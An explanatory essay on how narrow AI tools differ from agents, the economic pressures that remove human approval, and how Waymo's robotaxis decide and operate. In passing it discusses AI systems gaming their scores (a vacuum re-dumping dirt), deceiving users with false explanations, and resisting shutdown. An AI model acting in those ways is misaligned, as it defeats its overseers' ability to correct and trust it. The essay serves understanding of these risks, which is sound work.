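# From narrow AI tools to agents: self-driving cars, drones, home robots and the risk of losing control

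## What separates a narrow tool from an agent?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) long described the AI of their own day as narrow. A program played chess or recognised faces, did so only when a person ran it, and had no goals of its own. The first general-purpose agents were programs that use a language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text) to write code, browse websites and operate other programs. A common view had been that self-driving cars, drones and household robots would be the first AI systems to choose their own actions, and would bring with them the danger of a system pursuing a goal against people's wishes. As of December 2026, robotaxis carry passengers every day and some drones fly part of their missions without a pilot, while household robots are still in early trials.

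Judging the forecast against that outcome takes some care with words, because the forecast joins three distinctions that vary separately.

### Narrow or general, tool or agent, software or robot

A narrow system does only one kind of task, such as driving or recognising images, while a general-purpose system can do many kinds, including some that nobody specially built it for. Tools and agents differ in who decides what to do next. A tool gives information or carries out a single command, and a person chooses any further actions. An agent perceives its surroundings and chooses a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Autonomy is a matter of degree: how much a system does without human decision or approval. Systems also differ in whether they have a body. A robot senses and moves in the physical world (a car or drone counts when software controls it), while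 a software agent acts only through computers.

All eight combinations exist, though some only barely. Among software, a map application is a narrow tool because it computes a route and the driver does the rest. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, is just as narrow, but it counts as an agent because it chooses every move of a long game. A chatbot that only answers questions, as ChatGPT did at its release in 2022, is a general-purpose tool. *Why You Should Care About AI Agents* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) uses holiday planning to show how a general-purpose agent differs. GPT-4 could suggest an itinerary to a person who typed in dates and a budget, while an agent would look up the dates in the person's calendar and book the flights and hotels itself.

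Robots fill the other four places less evenly. A camera drone that keeps itself level but flies only where its pilot steers it is a narrow tool. A robotaxi is a narrow agent. Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet owns, makes over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. NEO, a general-purpose humanoid household robot from the company 1X, can switch between agent and tool. It does basic chores alone, but for a task it has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States uses it as a tool, steering it through a virtual-reality headset, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

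General-purpose agents with bodies are the smallest group. The robot maker Figure claims that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) contrasts this result with the much higher reliability that daily housework would need. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's language model Astra can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge using a robotic arm and a camera feed, although OpenAI did not design it for the physical world.

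### The textbook definition

Most of the field starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995). Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files or sending packets. An agent's behavior can be written as a function, f : P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. The chapter's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

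This computer science definition of an agent doesn't require a body, so it never implied that agents would come with robots. In an edition that still called a fully automated taxi somewhat beyond existing technology, Russell and Norvig also described a program that scans news sites, learns what each reader likes and sells advertising space. They judged the internet to be about as complex an environment as the physical world.

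The problem with this definition is that it is so broad. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, and *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Even a pocket calculator could count as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4". Russell and Norvig raise the calculator example themselves and answer that the concept of an agent is meant to help analyse systems, not to divide everything into agents and non-agents. That is a fair answer for an engineer designing a machine, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know which machines might escape human control.

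Later definitions did not settle the matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list seven of them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and some require far more than sensors and actuators. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's definition, for example, requires a system that acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject and reported no consensus definition, so it relied on comparisons instead. A program that breaks into a computer by itself is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, wherever the exact threshold lies.

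### Grading agency on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel repair the definition by giving up the yes-or-no question. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for autonomy adapts the levels that car engineers use for automated driving. At A.0 a system does only what its principal, the person or group it acts for, dictates. At A.2 a person must stay ready to take over at any moment. At A.4 the system does everything itself in certain circumstances, and people serve as a backup in others. At A.5 nobody oversees it. Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" to mean how far an agent relies on its own perceptions instead of its designer's built-in knowledge. Their example of failure is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches meanwhile, the wasp drags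 it back and checks again, dozens of times over. Because nobody supervises the wasp, it is highly autonomous in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, which is the one that matters for questions of control, but it has hardly any autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

The second dimension, efficacy, is a system's power to affect the world. It depends on how large a change the system can make and whether it acts inside a simulation, only through people, or directly in physical space, where nobody can reset what has happened. Goal complexity runs from one goal pursued directly (GC.1), through many subgoals that the system must order and balance (GC.4), to goals that the system sets for itself (GC.5). Generality runs from a single speciality (G.1), through a bundle of related tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3), to everything a human mind can do (G.5).

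The table shows ratings for five systems on the scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the robotaxi and the software agent. The other three ratings use their scales, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not rate those machines.

| System | Autonomy | Power to affect the world | Complexity of goals | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A.1: switches one heater | E.3: acts on a room directly, with minor effect | GC.1: holds one temperature | G.1: heating only |
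| Map application | A.1: computes routes on request | E.2: affects traffic only through drivers | GC.2: one goal, many turns | G.1: route-finding only |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | A.3: cleans alone, but its owner picks the rooms and frees it when it sticks | E.3: moves and cleans, with minor effect | GC.2: one goal, but it must cover the floor, avoid obstacles and stop | G.1: floors only |
| Robotaxi (Waymo) | A.4: drives without a human driver, may request help in rare cases | E.4: moves among people, with effects that nobody can undo | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort | G.2: the tasks of driving |
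| Software agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | E.3: works mostly through people, partly through computer operations | GC.4: coordinates several objectives | G.3: language, analysis and computer work |

The robotaxi equals or exceeds the software agent on every dimension except generality. So a system can be narrow and still be very much an agent, which the older picture of narrow AI without goals didn't allow for. The map application also plans routes, but its row differs greatly from the robotaxi's because a person does the driving.

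The ordering broadly agrees with the one in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a symposium at Oxford in 2025. Speakers there put the thermostat at the bottom, then the robot vacuum cleaner, which needs some internal model of the room, then the self-driving car, which must also handle situations it has never met. But they called the thermostat a low-impact device, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives it an E.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic that can operate a computer. Their scheme gives any direct physical effect at least a 3, however small. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scheme as a rule of thumb that needs refinement, and the thermostat's rating supports that. Adding the four numbers into a single score would make no sense.

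Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the bottom row, dates from 2024, so its grades understate what the software agents of late 2026 do unsupervised. The grades also describe a system in a particular setup. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools, memory or a new setting can change the same model's profile, so whether a model is a tool or an agent depends on what it can access and who approves its actions.

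### The causal test

High grades don't show why a system acts as it does. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test of whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects.

A firm and a rock can both produce an outcome efficiently, but only the firm acts as it does because of the outcome. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but a wider pipe would not change what the rock does.

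A small worked example shows what a tester would measure. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

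and if it chooses left, 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese goes right. Now the tester moves most of the cheese, so that q = 0.1, and lets the mouse find out over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse should switch to going left. If the tester instead leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so bad that p = 0.25, the mouse should again choose left, this time in order to slip right. A change of behaviour in response to such interventions marks the choice as a decision. By also cutting the links between the mouse's position and the cheese, the tester can work out that the cheese is what the mouse is after, with the position only a means to it.

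The thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some results of its actions. The training process adapts to changes in the world, but the system generally stops adapting once training ends.

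That makes the test stricter than it first looks. By this reasoning, much of a robot vacuum cleaner's goal-directedness comes from the company that programmed it. A software agent that runs on a language model is more interesting because a person can tell it that a command that used to copy files now deletes them. If it then avoids the command when it needs to keep the files, it has adapted without retraining, much as a human would. Kenton and colleagues used small diagrams as their examples and did not try their test on such systems.

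Kenton and colleagues admit that the test's result depends on how the tester draws the model. A variable can count as a goal merely because the real goal is missing from the diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the test needs special variables that stand for how each part of the world works, but the method never defines which variables qualify. The test can therefore find an agent in a situation drawn with those variables and miss it when they are left out. The paper also objects that the procedure is theoretical and that nobody can readily run it on a real machine. These are serious objections to using the test to detect agents, but its explanation of what "goal-directed" means holds up fairly well. Unlike the textbook definition, it gives a reason for excluding the thermostat.

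### The view that no present machine is an agent

Some scholars deny that current AI systems are agents at all. After the historian Yuval Harari claimed on television that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called this an erroneous way of thinking that was becoming dominant. She argues that an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and actions), and that machines currently have none of these abilities. She worries that people who credit machines with agency may lose sight of those who design and control them.

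She asserts in her essay that machines lack the four features but offers no way to check. The claim is less secure than she suggests for forethought and self-regulation, since software agents break a task into steps in advance and revise the steps when one fails, which looks like both features, at least from the outside. Intention and self-examination are harder to judge, and Simon and colleagues report that whether such systems really have intentions remains controversial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the issue through their definition of agency, arguing that a robot can find its way across a room without beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

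If Margaryan is right, general-purpose agents do not yet exist in any form, and saying that a machine "wants" to stay switched on is only a figure of speech. The dispute also affects whether a machine could ever be to blame for a death. But it does not affect questions about behaviour, such as how a robotaxi picks its next manoeuvre, how much of a flight a drone completes without a pilot, or whether an operator can halt a robot that is already moving. Most of the argument about shutdown is also about behaviour. A system that selects actions by their expected results may select one that prevents a shutdown, and it makes no difference to the operator whether the system meant to.

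### Loss of control, malfunction and misuse

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop, correct or redirect an AI system. The definition does not specify how much harm results.

A malfunctioning system, by contrast, is still under human control if people can take it out of service, whatever its safety record. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a self-driving car in San Francisco that struck a pedestrian, failed to register that she was pinned underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. The car performed its intended task badly, but people could still take such cars off the road. Waymo used that kind of power in November 2026, when it announced that it was withdrawing its cars from all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents, as FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reported.

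In misuse, the system remains under human control, but the person controlling it uses it to do harm. The examples in CSET's summary are scammers and cybercriminals. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a terrorist group whose agent faithfully helps it build a biological weapon.

Misalignment comes closer to loss of control. A misaligned system pursues a different objective from the one its makers intended, or reaches the intended one by unexpected means. Russell and Norvig give a harmless example. A vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up can maximise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. The machine works perfectly and the owner does not get a clean floor, but the owner can still switch it off. Misalignment becomes loss of control only if the system can also prevent people from switching it off.

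High autonomy is not the same as loss of control either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy, which they label A.5, "entails the loss of the principal's control", and they advise against building such systems unless their reach and abilities are tightly limited. They mean that nobody oversees the system. As long as the people who chose this arrangement can reverse it, they have delegated control but not yet lost it.

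## Why were tools expected to give way to agents?

People who worry about agents could build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute was a small charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent and was looking for safe goals to give it. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked the easier option of building tools. The replies to him contain most of the reasons for expecting agents to replace tools anyway.

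### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting. In Karnofsky's account, the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can always choose to build the version that reports. IBM's Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could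 just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky expected the same to hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, though he was not highly confident that all intelligence can be separated this way.

He also acknowledged that a tool might need more data than it had. At first it would propose how to collect the data, and a person would review the proposal. Once a review step proved unnecessary, programmers could let the system skip it. This is sensible, but removing reviews gradually turns a tool into an agent.

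Even Google Maps is a less certain example of a tool than it seems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that Google has a strong incentive to constantly experiment on its users to increase their use of the app. Many drivers also follow its routes without thinking, which changes the traffic that the app then measures. Even if the route calculation has no goal, the app and the company together have something much closer to one.

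### How much protection does approval give?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). One of his objections was that approving a plan protects people only if they understand it. The chess program Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a search through billions of possible move sequences. If a program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could check unaided that the protein would fold as predicted.

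Designers might require explanations that users can follow. The program would then have to model the user and choose explanations by how they affect the user's beliefs. If its score depended on the outcome, a false explanation that led the user to the right action could score higher than a true one. Yudkowsky claimed that "just make suggestions" is much harder to write as a program than as an English sentence, but not that any particular failure was certain.

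Some evidence suggests that human review is weak. Gwern notes that OpenAI struggled to get good human ratings of its language models' answers because raters easily accepted text that was fluent but wrong. But most of those raters were paid by the task or were ordinary users, and someone approving a plan that risks their own money or safety might check more carefully.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, raises a stranger objection. If a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A reader replied that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is a fair answer for a program that can only output routes, but it works less well for an AGI in tool mode, which could consider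 plans of any kind, including plans about itself.

These objections make tools look less safe than Karnofsky hoped, but they do not make agents look safer. An agent with a dangerous plan would carry it out without giving anyone the chance to notice.

### The price of waiting for a person

Karnofsky assumed that software normally gives advice. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory without opening a pop-up window for permission, and a car adjusts its own fuel mix. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to suggest how the worker should move. People notice the few programs that consult them and overlook the rest.

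Gwern's economic argument for expecting agents to replace tools rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a person's check takes up a fraction h of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay. However good the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

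The incentive to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes an hour to check it. Removing the check would make the process twice as fast. If the program becomes ten times faster, the process takes 66 minutes, 60 of which are spent on the check. Removing the check would then make the process 11 times faster, even though the person is no worse at the job than before.

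The person may also start to make the results worse. Gwern traces this change in "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and the players' contribution shrank to preparing openings.

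Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules never change and a mistake loses only a game. A mistake in financial markets costs more. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software made ruinous losses in 2012 before its staff could work out what was wrong. More human checks might have saved the firm, but Gwern argues that no firm in that business could have added them and stayed profitable.

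### Omohundro's missile-defence example

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to weapons as well as markets. His *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012) named self-driving vehicles, military drones and rapid financial transactions as applications that would lead machines to make their own decisions. His paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) argued that military and economic pressures were driving the development of autonomous systems. A journal published the paper the next year, and it became the most downloaded in the journal's history, according to Omohundro's *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014).

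In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a post partly taken from the paper, Omohundro argues that the pressure to make systems autonomous is strongest in war. A defence that waits for a person can respond only at human speed, and people may die if the response to a missile or a cyberattack is slow. (Radio jamming is another reason, since a drone that has lost contact with its pilot cannot get permission.) He also gives an economic reason. A program that runs a web business by itself, such as one renting out storage space, can be copied at very little cost, whereas a business that needs people has to hire more of them to expand.

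*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), another of Omohundro's posts, works through the design of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Its control software might seem to need only the goal of preventing incoming missiles from causing harm. But interceptors sometimes miss, and they are expensive. By Omohundro's figures, each interception takes two interceptors at $50,000 each, while the attacking rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software has to weigh the harm it expects to prevent against the cost of firing:

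fire if s × p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the rocket hits something valuable, H is the harm if it does, s is the chance that the interception works and C is its cost.

With C = $100,000, and invented values of s = 0.9 and H = $2 million, the software should fire whenever p is above about 5.6%. Firing at a rocket with a 30% chance of hitting a neighbourhood prevents an expected $540,000 of harm, which justifies the interception, while firing at one with a 1% chance prevents only $18,000. If many rockets arrive together, the software must also rank them and let some through, and no person could do these calculations for a dozen rockets in flight.

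Omohundro then cites a result from economics that a system will sometimes act inconsistently if no utility function (which assigns a number to how good each outcome is) can describe its choices. When lives are at stake, designers want to avoid that, so they build systems that choose the action with the highest expected utility. These systems can only approximate that choice, because a straightforward calculation for a system with S possible observations and A possible actions over N time steps takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. That is 10²¹ operations when S, A and N are all 10.

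The example is good evidence that speed pushes people out of individual decisions, but weaker evidence for an agent with wide-ranging goals. People still choose the value of H and decide when to switch the system on, and software that compares rockets doesn't need to consider anything else. Omohundro's further claim, that such systems would tend to protect themselves, needs a separate argument.

### From a map application to a self-driving car

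Yudkowsky observed in 2012 that AI programmers were more interested in making self-driving cars possible than in "just" Google Maps. The table compares the two on the same journey.

| Decision | Map application | Self-driving car | What the change saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Person chooses | Person chooses | Nothing |
| Which route to take | App proposes, driver accepts or changes it | Car chooses | A few seconds per trip |
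| What to do about a closed road | App proposes a detour, driver accepts or changes it | Car chooses | A few seconds and some missed turnings |
| When to turn, change lanes or slow down | Driver chooses | Car chooses | The driver's attention for the whole journey |
| Whether to brake for a pedestrian | Driver chooses | Car chooses | Human reaction time and lapses of attention |
| What the car does after the trip | Driver parks it | A robotaxi collects its next passenger | A driver's wage and hours of standing idle |

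A person can easily keep control of the route, because the choice comes minutes before it matters, but braking can't wait for approval. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres every second, so a car that asked permission to brake and waited two seconds for the answer would travel 28 metres first, which would make it unusable. The practical compromise is for a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, but this saves hardly any of that person's time. The last row accounts for most of the money, which a company can earn only by removing the driver altogether.

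Gwern makes the same point from the customer's side, arguing that people want to be driven to their destination rather than given good advice about a route. Competition removes decisions that customers find a burden, so it favours cars that drive themselves. But there is no obvious reason for it to remove decisions that customers value, such as where to go.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the sample survived. If the temperatures are random, the program needs roughly a thousand tests to find the limit to within about a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result,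 and keep halving the range, reaching the same precision in ten tests. For simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Programs do better when they can choose which parts of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on and how to design their own networks. The gains are largest where success is rare. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that could only study the record would have nothing to learn from. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve. AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

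He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can report its answer and take no other action. He admits that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The argument counts too many different things as actions. A program can choose which part of an image to examine without needing approval or putting anyone at risk. A system can also learn as an agent and then work as a tool. AlphaGo could show a human player its preferred move and let the player decide, as Karnofsky suggested for Watson. Requiring human approval slows learning mainly when the experiments take place in the real world, so it matters more for a robot arm than for a Go program.

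YouTube is a better example of the commercial value of agents. It switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". People had not been approving each recommendation before the switch, so the gain came from pursuing a longer-term result rather than from removing a human check.

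Language models then surprised both sides by gaining broad abilities mostly from predicting text that people had collected. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion from about 2023, one contributor judged both camps "fairly wrong" because AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet was hardly agentic. Another replied that development was still heading towards agents by default and that only coordination would prevent them. The software agents that followed support the second view. But a great deal of general ability came before the agency that was supposed to produce it, which counts against the strong form of Gwern's learning argument.

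### Can safer designs compete?

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that competition would shape AI but expected a different result. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described an economy of AI services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents while another designs machine parts. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could keep improving and cover as many tasks as a single general agent without any one system pursuing broad goals over a long period.

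This answers the competitive argument, because Drexler claims that bounded services would deliver the same value. But Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes, that nobody could build special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy before the jobs changed, so software that learns new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. The evidence so far is mixed. Robotaxis are specialised, while software agents run on general-purpose language models, even if each user gives them a limited task. Drexler's services can also act without waiting for approval. For example, a robotaxi ride is a bounded service, but nobody approves the braking. So if Drexler is right, the economy can do without one all-purpose agent but will still have many narrow ones.

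Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more thorough alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. Gwern's economic argument still applies to it as a replacement for agents, because someone else has to carry out its recommendations.

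Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. This deals better with competitive pressure, because a company could keep a check without losing much speed. In the earlier example, replacing the one-hour human check with a one-minute automatic one would cut the process from 66 minutes to seven. But the company would still be running an agent, and its safety would depend on how accurate the guardrail's estimates were.

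Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for limiting autonomy rather than for a different design. They describe five levels of control that a language model can have over a program. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model decides which branch of the program to follow, then which functions to run and with what inputs, and then whether to continue with another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They oppose only this level, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The qualification matters because ordinary coding agents write and run new code all the time, often within restrictions that people have set.

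They argue that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. They recall that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that it took people comparing different warning systems to expose the false alarm. This example balances that of Iron Dome. An unnecessary interception wastes $100,000, whereas an unnecessary nuclear strike could kill millions, so a slow human check is worth far more before a nuclear strike.

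The paper doesn't adequately address competition, though. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but they also accept that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy increases, which is the benefit a competitor would want. They discuss the hope that fully autonomous AI might help to solve global problems, but not a developer's fear of losing customers to a less cautious rival.

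People had raised that problem with Karnofsky in 2012, arguing that teams racing for power would build agents whatever anyone advised. He replied that such teams would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. His reply in effect concedes that tools might not win out over agents by themselves. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Such limits would have to bind every serious competitor, because a company that keeps its human checks while its rivals drop theirs works more slowly and spends more on wages.

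## How does a self-driving car decide what to do, and how widely is it used?

Of the robots in the forecast, robotaxis have most clearly reached everyday use. Waymo has described in some detail how its cars make each decision.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that is blocking half its lane, while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The car can brake and let the cyclist through, or pull out and pass the van immediately.

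A self-driving car first has to sense the street. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), each of the three kinds of sensor on its cars has a different strength. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, gives their exact shape and position. Radar tracks their speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map of the street's permanent layout, so the onboard computer can concentrate on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

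Software then builds a picture of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that merges camera, lidar and radar signals over time and produces a set of objects with their properties. In the example, these would include a stationary van and a cyclist moving towards the car. A second component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images). It handles rare scenes that are hard to understand from shapes and speeds alone. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for instance, the lane beside it may be clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so the faster component handles ordinary driving.

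The car must also predict where the cyclist will go. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, presents a method called MotionLM, which predicts a road user's next small movement from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. MotionLM can also predict the movements of several road users jointly, which is useful here because the cyclist may slow down if the car pulls out.

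Next the software generates possible paths for the car itself. In Waymo's design, a separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The car then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow the approved path. The whole process repeats with new sensor readings, so the car can drop its plan if the cyclist suddenly stops.

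### Braking or passing

An invented example shows how software could choose between the two paths. Suppose the designers score each path by

cost = 10,000 × collision probability + seconds of delay,

and the software picks the path with the lowest cost. It estimates that braking carries a collision probability of 0.0001 and a delay of 4 seconds, while passing carries a collision probability of 0.001 and no delay.

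- Braking costs 10,000 × 0.0001 + 4 = 5.
- Passing costs 10,000 × 0.001 + 0 = 10.

So the car brakes. If the cyclist turned into a side street and the probability of a collision while passing fell below 0.0005, passing would score better than braking and the car would pull out.

The number 10,000 means that the designers treat one collision as equal to 10,000 seconds of delay, or nearly three hours. If they had chosen 1,000 instead, the penalty would be 4.1 for braking and 1 for passing, and the same car with the same sensors would pass the van. The formula resembles Omohundro's rule for firing an interceptor, in which people also set the values and software compared the options.

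Waymo trains its driving model to produce safe, comfortable and lawful sequences of actions, partly by giving it rewards and penalties in a simulator. The model learns to balance caution against delay during training, so engineers can't look up a single number that sets this balance.

A self-driving car also typically plans only seconds ahead, which is enough to prepare for a junction. For example, researchers use a public Waymo dataset to test how well programs predict road users' movements over the next eight seconds.

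The invented score doesn't include the car's own future either. The car protects itself from damage when it avoids a collision, but only because collisions worsen a path's score. If staff plan to switch the car off that evening or replace its software, no path's score changes. A trained system might conceivably pick up a preference that nobody intended, but the qualities Waymo says it rewards all concern driving.

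### Learning the steps together

Early self-driving cars used a separate program for each task. One detected pedestrians, another tracked cars and a third detected when the light turned green. Waymo found this arrangement impossible to maintain as its service grew, and replaced it with fewer, larger models.

A pure end-to-end system goes furthest in this direction, using one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. During training, a program compares the network's driving with better driving, then works backwards through the network, adjusting every part that contributed to the difference. If the network pulled out too close to the cyclist, for example, training may change how it chooses a path, how it predicts cyclists' movements or how it judges their speed from the image. Developers don't have to decide beforehand which features of the scene matter. Tesla and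 the British company Wayve are the best-known developers to favour this approach.

Waymo also trains its model end to end, but requires it to produce some results that engineers and other programs can inspect, such as objects and the layout of the road. The validation layer and the simulator both use these results. The company argues that without them, it is hard to find out why a car did what it did. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, or make confident errors, and that a car can't refresh the page and try again.

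Thirumalai was criticising his competitors' designs, so his verdict is not neutral. His argument about inspection is reasonable, but a second check still depends on the information it gets. If every sensor misses the cyclist, the validation layer may approve a path that hits the cyclist.

Most of the learning takes place away from the road. Waymo uses a simulator in which other vehicles react to what the car does, because traffic in a replayed recording does not. A separate model, the Critic, searches records of real trips for bad driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. The cars receive the new version only after a safety review. Waymo also trains models that are too big to run in a car, then uses them to train smaller ones that fit.

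### What Level 4 means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automated driving by how much of the work a person still has to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes Levels 2 to 5 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The table adds Levels 0 and 1.

| Level | What the system does | What a person must do |
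|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, with no supervision | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

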